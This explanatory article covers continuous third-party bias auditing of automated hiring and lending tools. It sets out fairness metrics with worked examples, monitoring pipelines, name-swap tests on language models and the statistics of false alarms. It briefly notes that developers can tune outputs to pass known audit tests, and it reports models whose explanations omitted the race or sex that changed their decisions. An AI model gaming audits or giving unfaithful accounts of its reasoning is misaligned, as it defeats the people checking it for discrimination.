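# Continuous third-party bias auditing of machine-learning systems: how it works, what it can detect and how it is checked

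## What a continuous third-party bias audit is and what it measures

A continuous bias audit repeatedly measures how a deployed decision system treats different groups of people, either on a schedule or after each change to the system. It is a third-party audit if the auditor neither built the system nor uses it. Most of these systems rely on machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict something about a new person, such as whether a borrower will repay. Employers, lenders, landlords and welfare offices act on these predictions, and laws in many countries restrict them from treating people unequally by race, sex, age or another protected attribute.

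A continuous third-party bias audit involves four parties. In a hypothetical hiring example, a software company, the provider, sells a tool that scores job applications. A supermarket chain, the deployer, buys the tool and invites everyone who scores above a cut-off to an interview. An outside firm, the auditor, receives the chain's records each month, compares invitation rates across groups of applicants, and reports its findings, often with a suggested correction. The regulator, which for US hiring is chiefly the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), can investigate the chain and take it to court.

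The split between provider and deployer affects where an auditor should look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the safety and security of the most capable general-purpose models, concentrates on developers because they control a system's basic behaviour. That reasoning applies only partly to bias, because the provider controls the scores but the chain chooses the cut-off and its advertisements influence who applies. The same tool can therefore produce similar invitation rates across groups at one employer and very different rates at another.

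### Origins

Social scientists were testing for discrimination long before this software existed. In a paired-application study, researchers answer each job advertisement with two applications that differ only in a name or some other sign of race or sex, then count the replies. Because the researchers wrote both applications, they know that qualifications cannot explain a gap in replies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field led by Sasha Costanza-Chock, traces some designs for algorithm audits back to these studies. US regulators relied on employers' own records instead. In 1978 the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Guidelines set out how employers should compare the rates at which groups pass a test, and how they could defend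 a test that produced a gap.

Audits of algorithms drew wide attention in the 2010s. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did similar work on commercial face-analysis software. Until then, the US standards institute NIST had regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring demographic differences, according to *Outsider Oversight* (2022) by Raji, Xu and colleagues. Outsiders carried out both the COMPAS and Gender Shades audits without being invited. A monitoring service examines the same kind of software, but its method is closer to the routine counting expected of employers under the 1978 Guidelines.

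### Internal, contracted and independent auditors

The provider's or deployer's own staff conduct internal audits. They have the best access and can question the colleagues who built the system, but the firm picks the tests and decides whether anyone outside learns the result. Even so, an internal review at Amazon in 2015 halted a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women, according to Farley and Lansang (2025) in *AI Auditing*.

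A contracted auditor is an outside firm or researcher that the audited company pays. The work these auditors do varies a good deal. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two contracted audits of candidate-screening companies. Researchers examined pymetrics' code and ran it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, partly by reading its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the company.

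A fully independent auditor has no contract with the organization it audits, and often no permission either. ProPublica is the standard example. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while independent auditors publish but have the least access. Independent auditors can also lose the access they have. Farley and Lansang recount that in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its delivery of political advertisements.

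The term "third-party" has no settled meaning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reserves it for auditors without a contract and calls paid outsiders "second-party". Farley and Lansang make the same distinction but call paid outsiders "external". Raji and colleagues apply "third-party" to ostensibly independent bodies engaged to conduct an audit, and note that some people extend it to any hired consultant. The disagreement has had practical effects. When pymetrics marketed its audit as third-party, researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. The broad sense is more useful for monitoring services because the client normally pays. In this sense, a third-party auditor is anyone who neither built nor uses the system, but readers of the audit still need to know who paid for it.

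### Single audits, monitoring and certificates

A single audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. Suppose an auditor examines the supermarket chain's tool in January. In March the provider releases a new version, and in June a recruiting campaign brings in thousands of school-leavers. The January figures cover neither change. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that one-time assessments of general-purpose models can also quickly become outdated or incomplete.

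Repeating the audit also lets the auditor see whether a correction worked. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose software charges higher premiums in certain parts of town. The auditor traces the gap to old accident data from a time when many young drivers lived there, introduces controls, and checks in later audits that premiums there come down.

A certificate is a statement that a system met a named standard on a certain date. An audit is the examination that may or may not lead to one, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts certification and regulatory inspection in a category separate from other audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would bring certification and auditing closer by requiring an external audit to end in a determined outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. By that standard, a monthly sheet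 of ratios with no threshold is not an audit. The requirement is reasonable, but a company can easily present a bare "pass" as covering more than the audit tested. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised its product as "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method. The claim did not address the legal challenges to how the company had collected its face images.

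### What the auditor can see

At a minimum, an auditor needs the tool's scores or decisions and each applicant's group, which are enough to compare invitation rates. If the auditor can also submit made-up applications and read the scores, it can run a paired-application study on the software. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this ability black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works regardless of how the system is built.

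Counting a tool's mistakes takes more. The auditor then needs records of outcomes, for instance which of the people hired did the job well, and preferably the inputs too. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, collect real audits that show how uneven this access is:

- In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances. It had only tables of right and wrong decisions by group, with no individual records and no way to query the model. Its analysis still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.
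- ProPublica obtained individual COMPAS scores through a public-records request and matched them with what the defendants later did.
- In 2023 the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net had neither labelled records nor query access to the family-benefits agency's fraud model. It built a replica and ran invented typical cases through it.

Zaccour and colleagues found in simulations that tables by group still gave reliable comparisons at the usual settings after random noise was added to protect people's privacy. Audits using individual records were more fragile. An auditor could leave unimportant inputs out of the queries without harm, but leaving out one important input could produce a misleading result.

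An auditor with the training data can check whom the tool learned from, and might find that nearly all the past hires used as good examples were men. Casper and colleagues class this as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to source code, documentation and the firm's internal test results. Access to the model itself, which they call white-box, lets the auditor examine its internal numbers and study how it arrives at a score. They point out that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on exactly the cases they cover. The levels of access are not strictly cumulative, since an auditor may have the whole model but see none of its training data.

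### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

US employment law distinguishes between treating people unequally on purpose (disparate treatment) and using a neutral rule that has an unequal effect (disparate impact). If the chain instructs the tool to mark down women, that is disparate treatment, and the case depends on proving intent. Disparate impact requires no such proof. A cut-off score that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it excludes one group disproportionately and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who shows this can still lose if it refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another method that serves the business comparably well with a smaller disparity. Monthly counts of invitations are mainly evidence of effect and rarely establish intent, though they may prompt someone to look for it.

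The federal government is challenging disparate impact. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its interpretations, including the 1978 Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to Mondaq's summary, the department's own framework would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would leave employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions over many years have found no conflict in enforcing the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions together. The EEOC has moved to rescind the Guidelines, and according to the National Law Review, its agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

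This changes less for an auditor than one might expect. The statute itself still provides for disparate-impact claims, so, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues, liability will not disappear along with the Guidelines. Rules outside federal law, such as New York City's audit law, also use the same arithmetic.

### The measures, on one table

Suppose 400 people apply to the supermarket chain in one month, half from group A and half from group B. Suppose also that we know which of them could do the job, including those the chain turned away. No real employer knows this, and real records of who is "able" may be skewed, but the assumption makes the definitions easier to understand.

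| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Able to do the job | 100 | 50 |
| Able and invited | 80 | 40 |
| Not able to do the job | 100 | 150 |
| Not able but invited | 20 | 30 |
| All invited | 100 | 70 |

The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If 100 of 200 people in group A and 70 of 200 in group B receive it, the selection rates are 50% and 35%. The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

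Under the **four-fifths rule** of the 1978 Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool fails. The rule comes with a qualification about chance. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The common test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by luck alone. Pooling the groups, the chain invited 170 of 400 people, or 42.5%, and the calculation runs:

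z = (0.50 − 0.35) / √(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.0

By convention, a z value beyond about 2 is significant, so luck is a poor explanation for this difference. If each group had 20 applicants and the employer invited 10 from one and 7 from the other, the impact ratio would still be 0.70, but z would fall to about 1.

**Equal opportunity** requires that people who could do the job have the same chance of an invitation in each group. The tool invites 80 of 100 such people in group A and 40 of 50 in group B, which is 80% in both. **Equalised odds** adds the same condition for people who could not do the job. The tool invites 20 of 100 of them in group A and 30 of 150 in group B, which is 20% in both, so it satisfies both measures.

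**Calibration by group** requires that, among applicants with the same score, the share able to do the job is the same in each group. If "invite" and "reject" are treated as the tool's two scores, 80% of those with "invite" are able in group A but only 57% in group B (40 of 70). Of those with "reject", 20% are able in group A and about 8% in group B (10 of 130), so the tool is badly calibrated. The share of invited applicants who are able is the tool's precision, and equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. A score with more levels can be perfectly calibrated and still miss predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

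### Why the measures disagree

On the same 400 applicants, then, the tool passes equal opportunity and equalised odds and fails the four-fifths rule and calibration. There is no slip in the arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains why measures based on error rates and measures based on precision come apart. Write p for the base rate (the share of a group that is able), PPV for precision, FNR for the false negative rate (the share of able people whom the tool rejects) and FPR for the false positive rate (the share of people not able whom it invites). Then, within any group:

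FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting applicants. In a group of N applicants, pN are able, and the tool correctly invites pN(1 − FNR) of them. If precision is PPV, each correct invitation comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong invitations, and dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants who are not able gives the false positive rate. For group A the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.20, as in the table.

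If two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision in both, the first factor differs while the second is the same, so at least one of the error rates must also differ. The only useful exception is a tool that never invites anyone unable to do the job.

Improving a tool on one fairness measure can therefore make it worse on another. Suppose the provider retunes the tool so that precision in group B rises to 80%, matching group A, while the tool still finds 80% of the able applicants. The formula gives a new false positive rate for group B of 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 7%, which reduces wrong invitations from 30 to 10. The tool now satisfies predictive parity but no longer satisfies equalised odds. The chain invites only 50 people from group B, and the impact ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.50. If the chain instead added ten invitations to the original 70 for group B, it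 would reach the four-fifths threshold, but at least one of that group's error rates would move away from group A's, whoever received them.

In the dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, ProPublica pointed to the error rates and Northpointe, the company behind the score, pointed to the precision. Both had their figures right. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and its precision was similar in both groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. Because the base rates were unequal, the error rates had to differ, and Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. A false positive harms a defendant because a high score can bring a harsher penalty, whereas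 a job applicant is harmed by a false negative.

The identity does not determine which measure a monitoring service should watch. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. US law also supports using selection rates in hiring, since a disparate-impact case begins with a gap in those rates, and evidence about who could do the job comes in when the employer defends its test. Selection rates are also available sooner. The chain knows every month whom it invited, but it may take a year to learn which of its hires were good at the job, and it never learns this about the people it did not hire.

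## How a monitoring service works, from data feed to alert

An auditor has to build a table like the previous section's, which listed 400 applicants, from separate sets of records. The supermarket chain keeps application forms in one system and the tool's scores in another. It stores answers to diversity questionnaires apart from both so that recruiters cannot see them. A monitoring service joins these records every month and loses some applicants at nearly every join. Even a complete table cannot show whether a gap comes from the tool or from differences between the applicants, so some services also run paired-application tests on the tool.

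### Assembling one month of records

The data feed starts with a log, which should record each application's identifier, date, vacancy and score, the version of the tool, the cut-off in force that day and the recruiter's decision. Without the cut-off and the decision, an auditor can compare scores but not invitations to interview. Some applicants never reach the log, perhaps because the software could not read their files. If most of them belong to one group, an auditor relying on the log will underestimate the problem. Real feeds can hold less than this. In an audit of a résumé-scoring tool from the company Endorsed, Warden AI (2025) lists its data as past candidates' names and scores, exported in bulk. These data are enough to study how the tool scores people, but not whom employers went on to interview.

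The service next needs each applicant's demographic group, which US employers usually ask for on a voluntary form. Classet, a hiring-software company that Warden AI audits, describes completion rates as notoriously low in its help page *Third Party Bias Audit*. The auditing firm BABL AI reports in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* that software vendors often bring little or no demographic data.

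Low response can distort the impact ratio as well as shrink the sample if applicants' likelihood of responding depends on the decision. Suppose that, in both group A and group B, half of the invited applicants fill in the form because the chain reminds them before the interview, but only a tenth of the rejected applicants do. The service's data then cover 60 people from group A, 50 of them invited, and 48 from group B, 35 of them invited. The selection rates are 83% and 73%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.88, although the true ratio is 0.70. An auditor can catch this by comparing the respondents with the whole log, since 79% of respondents were invited but only 42.5% of all applicants were. Classet deals with low response by estimating each applicant's group, which introduces other errors.

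Outcomes are the last data to arrive, and the error rates exclude anyone who leaves the process before a performance review. DataRobot (2021), a vendor of machine-learning software, required clients to upload the actual outcome of each scored case before its bias monitoring would work, even if they only wanted to compare selection rates.

The service also has to choose a time window. If the chain's 400 applicants arrive evenly over four weeks, a weekly report on the same gap has a z value of only about 1.5, so the gap could be due to chance. But a longer window can hide a sudden fault. Suppose the tool invites half of each group for three weeks, and then a bad release cuts group B's rate to 20% in the fourth. The impact ratio is 0.40 for that week but 0.85 for the month, which passes the four-fifths rule.

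### From a ratio to an alert

To compute selection rates from scores, the service needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change which group appears to be favoured. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's large language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When the researchers counted only a 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When they counted 4 and above, white applicants passed more often, and at 3 and above the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, but a service that did not know the employer's cut-off could have reported any of these results.

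The service then compares the month's figure with a baseline, which may be a fixed threshold such as four-fifths or the tool's own result from a test before launch. A launch baseline works well for detecting change, but it is poor at detecting a disparity that was there from the beginning. If the ratio was 0.72 at launch, a fall to 0.70 probably won't trigger an alert. The comparison is not valid if someone redefines the groups or changes the cut-off between the two measurements.

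*Bias drift for models in production*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes the alert rule in its SageMaker Clarify software. The client sets an allowed range for a bias measure. The software resamples the live records many times (the bootstrap) and uses the spread of the results to calculate a confidence interval around the current figure. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

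For the chain's 400 applicants, a 95% interval of this kind around the ratio of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.86. If the allowed range starts at 0.80, the two overlap and no alert follows, even though the gap had a z value of 3. The z value tests whether the two selection rates differ at all, while the alert requires confidence that the ratio is below 0.80. The best estimate is still 0.70 and most of the interval lies below 0.80, so AWS is too generous in interpreting an overlap to mean that the true value probably lies within the allowed range. Small groups have wide intervals that nearly always overlap the range, so the absence of an alert about them means very little. The next section covers the statistical problem of setting the threshold.

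According to AWS's *Bias Drift Violations*, the monitoring job writes each breach of the baseline to a file. It also publishes its figures to AWS's general monitoring system, where the client can attach an alarm to them, as AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis* explains. If the client doesn't set up an alarm, the breach is still recorded in the file but may go unnoticed.

The written report should give the counts behind the ratio (how many people applied, how many of them are in the log and how many have a known group), as well as the version and cut-off in force. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes the report automatically and marks each measure "pass", "investigate" or "fail". Most of these researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Their report shows each measure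 under both a strict research threshold and a looser one for executives and lawyers. It labels the looser version openly, but that is the version a busy client is most likely to pass on.

### Checks on the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can look for signs of bias before the tool scores anyone. Suppose the provider trained the tool on records of 1,000 past employees, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Each record is labeled "good hire" or not, based on a manager's rating. The "good hire" label went to 480 people in group A and 80 in group B.

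The first check is how well each group is represented. AWS measures this with class imbalance, which is the difference between the group sizes divided by their total. Here it is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6, and zero would mean equal numbers. The imbalance matters because the tool has only 80 successful employees from group B to learn from, but imbalance is not a defect in itself, since groups also differ in size in the population.

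The auditor then compares the share of favourable labels in each group, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a difference of 20 percentage points. A tool that predicts these labels well will tend to reproduce the gap. The auditor cannot tell from this gap whether employees in group B performed worse or their managers underrated them.

The service also needs to count missing values by group. If 9% of all records lack a work history, the share may be 5% in group A and 25% in group B. Barking Iguana's *Keeping Watch on Bias After Launch*, a blog post about AWS's tools, illustrates the possible effect with an invented lender that starts accepting applications through brokers, who send proof of income in a format its software cannot read. The income field is left blank most often for self-employed applicants, and the model treats a blank as a sign of little credit history. The approval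 rate for self-employed applicants falls from 54% to 38%, but they make up only 7% of applicants, so the overall rate falls by about one point. Self-employment is not a protected attribute, but the same fault could just as easily affect a protected group. A monthly count of blank fields by group, in both live and training data, would reveal the fault quickly.

Data can also be present for every group but less accurate for one. Gaebler and colleagues used software to transcribe applicants' video interviews. If such software makes more mistakes with some accents, those speakers' answers will appear weaker in the transcripts given to a model. An auditor can have people check a sample of transcripts from each group and compare the error rates. An auditor can check labels the same way, by having a second manager rate a sample of employees from each group without seeing the first rating.

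DataRobot's software compares a model's inputs across groups and plots each difference against the input's importance to the model. In its hiring example, applicants under 40 had done more internships than older ones, and internships had a large effect on the model's predictions. That is a reason to investigate, since internships might be a fair requirement or might mostly indicate age.

These checks require a table of labeled past cases. But as Gaebler and colleagues point out, a language model can rate applicants from a written instruction, without learning from any employer's past ratings. In that case, the auditor has to work mainly from the model's answers.

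### Test applications that differ only in a name

Paired test applications can distinguish unequal treatment by the tool from differences in qualifications among that month's applicants, as they do in studies of human employers. A few researchers had tried them on language models before Gaebler and colleagues proposed using them in the bias audits that regulators were starting to require.

The researchers started with the 801 Texas applications they had obtained through a public-records request. They removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges, then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Each version received a name typical of its group and a college drawn at random from three comparable, diverse Texas universities. Eight models then rated the versions, and generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and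 Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

The result of a paired test depends entirely on the pairs in which the tool makes different decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings, with a distinctively white name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, treated both profiles alike in 94% of pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so:

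gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired decisions, compares the same two counts:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

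Gao and colleagues set each model to give its most likely answer every time. Many deployed systems instead pick among likely answers at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, recommends measuring how often answers change when the input stays the same, using the deployed system's setting. If swapping the name changes no more answers than rerunning the same input does, the comparison is uninformative and does not show that the system is fair.

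Small technical changes can also change a borderline result. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), running models in a more compact 8-bit number format changed five of 90 pass-or-fail verdicts, all among the six closest to the pass mark. An auditor therefore needs to test the model in the exact configuration the employer uses.

Some careful tests find no statistically significant bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on medical cases, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction. They also describe a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the researchers fixed the analysis in advance. None of its 36 planned comparisons of names remained significant after correction, and switching between rating and ranking the applicants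 had effects about as large as changing the names.

### What a name signals besides race

A name suggests social class as well as race, so a difference in how a system treats two names may partly reflect class. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, because with only one the auditor cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name. Adding names does not remove the class problem if class and race are correlated across the whole list.

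In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of signal for a user's race affects models' answers. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain statement. Different signals for the same race shifted the answers in only partly similar ways, with an average correlation of about 0.66, while the same kind of signal for different races produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.98.

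An auditor who relied on a single signal would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong in 32% of cases, assuming the direction that most signals showed was correct. The majority may be wrong, but names rarely differed from it. Most of the disagreement came from dialect and conversation history. The finding therefore supports adding other signals to a name test much more strongly than it supports dropping names.

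A test can also find no gap because the model did not pick up the demographic signal, such as a name associated with one race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the race of users with Black-associated first names, it answered "Black" in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues used full names inside long applications, and in most cases the models they tested identified the intended race more than 90% of the time. Asking the model to infer race takes little effort, and a null result is hard to interpret without this check.

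When auditors add more signals for realism, it becomes harder to tell which signal caused a difference in results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by about 1% to 3%. But besides different names, titles and pronouns, the men's résumés contained words like "decisive" and the women's contained words like "empathetic".

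The researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording on 300 résumés. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording accounted for the rest. Both effects could matter to real applicants, who may well describe themselves in such terms. But an employer would need a different remedy for each, so a report that gives only the combined figure omits information the client needs.

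### Whether the tests resemble real hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple test: screening résumés under instructions not to discriminate. The four open-source models they tested showed gaps in interview rates of less than about 2 percentage points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

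Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers then removed the language about diversity on Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause, but the gaps persisted. They also examined one model's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent group, and none mentioned race or sex.

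Gaebler and colleagues had found much more stable results, which changed only modestly when they reworded the instructions, added a reminder of anti-discrimination guidance, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. But they ran these variations on a single model, and Karvonen and Marks tried more disruptive ones. An auditor cannot know in advance which pattern a client's tool will follow, so the test should use the client's own instructions and job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that even their tests usually lacked detailed job descriptions.

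The applications can also be unrealistic. Yashwant and colleagues use language models to write test résumés cheaply enough to repeat the audit after every update. They warn that a model instructed to change only a person's apparent group may also change how qualified that person seems. Their software therefore writes a neutral résumé first and adds the group signal in a separate step. They also recommend using one family of models to write the résumés and another to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style. In their demonstration, one of the borderline findings concerned the neutral version, which carried no group signal.

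Even a perfect pair of test résumés misses some kinds of unequal effect. Suppose the chain's tool marks down anyone with a two-year career break. A test résumé with such a break gets the same low score under a man's name and a woman's, so the tool passes. If more women than men in the real applicant pool have taken breaks, the monthly counts will still show fewer invitations for women. Similarly, when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group membership from the real applications, the gaps between groups changed little. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also states that a paired test captures influence within the model, not causation in the world outside it.

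### What the services document

Most public information about commercial services comes from the companies and their clients. Warden AI, which audits hiring software, describes itself in *Warden AI*, an OECD catalogue entry that the OECD has not vetted. The company says it combines its own independent data with clients' live or historical records, and admits that the data are sometimes insufficient for certain groups.

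Warden AI's clients describe quite different audits. Endorsed describes a monthly analysis of past candidates' scores. Whippy, a messaging company, says that Warden AI created thousands of artificial profiles with identical qualifications, and reports ratios close to 1.0 and a pass for every group. Another client, inploi, says in *Fair, transparent and audited* that Warden AI used thousands of real CVs, collected with consent, alongside artificial ones.

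A buyer comparing these results needs to know which method produced each one. A ratio near 1.0 on identical profiles shows that the signals tested have little effect on the tool's decisions, but it is little evidence of invitation rates among real applicants. The four-fifths threshold is a lenient standard for identical profiles. A tool that invited 50% of the men's versions and 42% of the women's would pass with a ratio of 0.84, even though changing only the name reduced invitations by 8 per 100 profiles.

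FairNow sells automated monitoring and also does third-party audits. Its *AI Bias Assessments* promises real-time alerts and recommendations, and offers a proprietary library of synthetic data for clients with few demographic records. The company calls the resulting assessments accurate but does not explain there how it built the library. It cautions that a large gap between groups does not always indicate bias, because one group's candidates may meet a job's requirements more often.

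Amazon's Clarify was a tool that clients ran themselves, and it served both lenders and employers. It launched in December 2020 with checks on training data, finished models and live decisions, according to *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021). AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to the company's *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features, and *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* announces the same terms for the companion monitoring service. AWS tells clients who need a replacement that Clarify's bias measures are standard formulas, which they can compute with free software from label counts and tables of right and wrong decisions.

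## Telling a real disparity from chance when testing never stops

A monitoring service that reports every month will sometimes find a gap between groups by chance when the tool is fair, and will sometimes miss a real gap. Both errors are common when one group is small. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed gaps, so an auditor who wants fewer of both needs more data or a more efficient test.

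### False alarms from a fair tool

Suppose the supermarket chain's tool is fair and invites half of all applicants, and that 50 minority applicants arrive each month. Hold the majority's invitation rate at exactly 50%. The minority group's impact ratio then falls below 0.8 whenever the tool invites 19 or fewer of the 50. That is as likely as getting at most 19 heads in 50 coin tosses, which happens about 6% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is:

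1 − (1 − 0.0595)¹² ≈ 0.52

This figure counts only the months that look bad for the minority group. In another 3% of months, the tool invites 32 or more of the 50, so the majority's ratio falls below 0.8 instead. Counting both kinds of alarm raises the yearly figure to about 69%.

Smaller groups make false alarms more likely. If the auditor splits the 50 applicants into 25 men and 25 women, each half has an 11% chance of falling below 0.8 in any month, and there is about a 95% chance that at least one will do so within a year. A significance test accounts for group size, but repeating it still increases the chance of a false alarm. Twelve separate monthly tests at the 5% level give a fair tool a 46% chance of at least one.

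### Missed disparities

Now suppose the tool really does treat the groups differently. It invites 35% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants, of whom there are 1,000 a month, so the true impact ratio is 0.70. For a test at the 5% level, the smallest gap that counts as significant is:

1.96 × √(0.493 × 0.507 × (1/50 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.142

The true gap is 15 points, barely more than the 14.2 needed for the test to detect a disparity. Because the measured gap varies from month to month, the test detects the disparity only about half the time, a probability known as its power. The 1,000 majority applicants add little power, because about 95% of the variance in the measured gap comes from the 50 minority applicants. Amazon's stricter alert rule would detect this disparity in only about one month in nine if the allowed range started at 0.8.

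Pooling two months of data raises the power to about 84%. But the sample an auditor needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 16 months of data. Pooling also assumes that the tool and the applicants have stayed the same. If the auditor pools vacancies as well, opposite gaps at individual positions can cancel out.

The simplest way to control false alarms over the year is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With twelve monthly tests, each must be significant at about the 0.4% level. This keeps the chance of a false alarm within the year below 5%, but each test then detects the 15-point gap only about one time in five.

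### Many groups and many measures

An auditor usually makes more than one comparison a month. Suppose the service compares each of ten groups (five racial groups, split by sex) with the other applicants on two measures. At the 5% level, those 20 comparisons produce an average of one false alarm a month for a fair tool. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would be 64%. They are not quite independent, since both measures use the same applicants, but this does not change the average.

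The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is milder than Bonferroni's correction because it limits the share of false alarms among all the alarms raised, instead of the chance of raising even one. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to decide which groups to flag. The auditor sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool were fair) from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons and a 5% limit, the auditor compares the smallest with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its threshold and flags that comparison and every one before it.

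The procedure reduces the chance of detection only slightly when many groups are at a disadvantage, since the tenth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.025. If only one group is at a disadvantage, its p-value usually has to pass the strictest threshold, which in the example lowers the chance of detecting the 15-point gap in a given month from about half to about one in six. The guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also requires groups that do not overlap. An auditor who reports on women, on Black applicants and on Black women breaks that condition.

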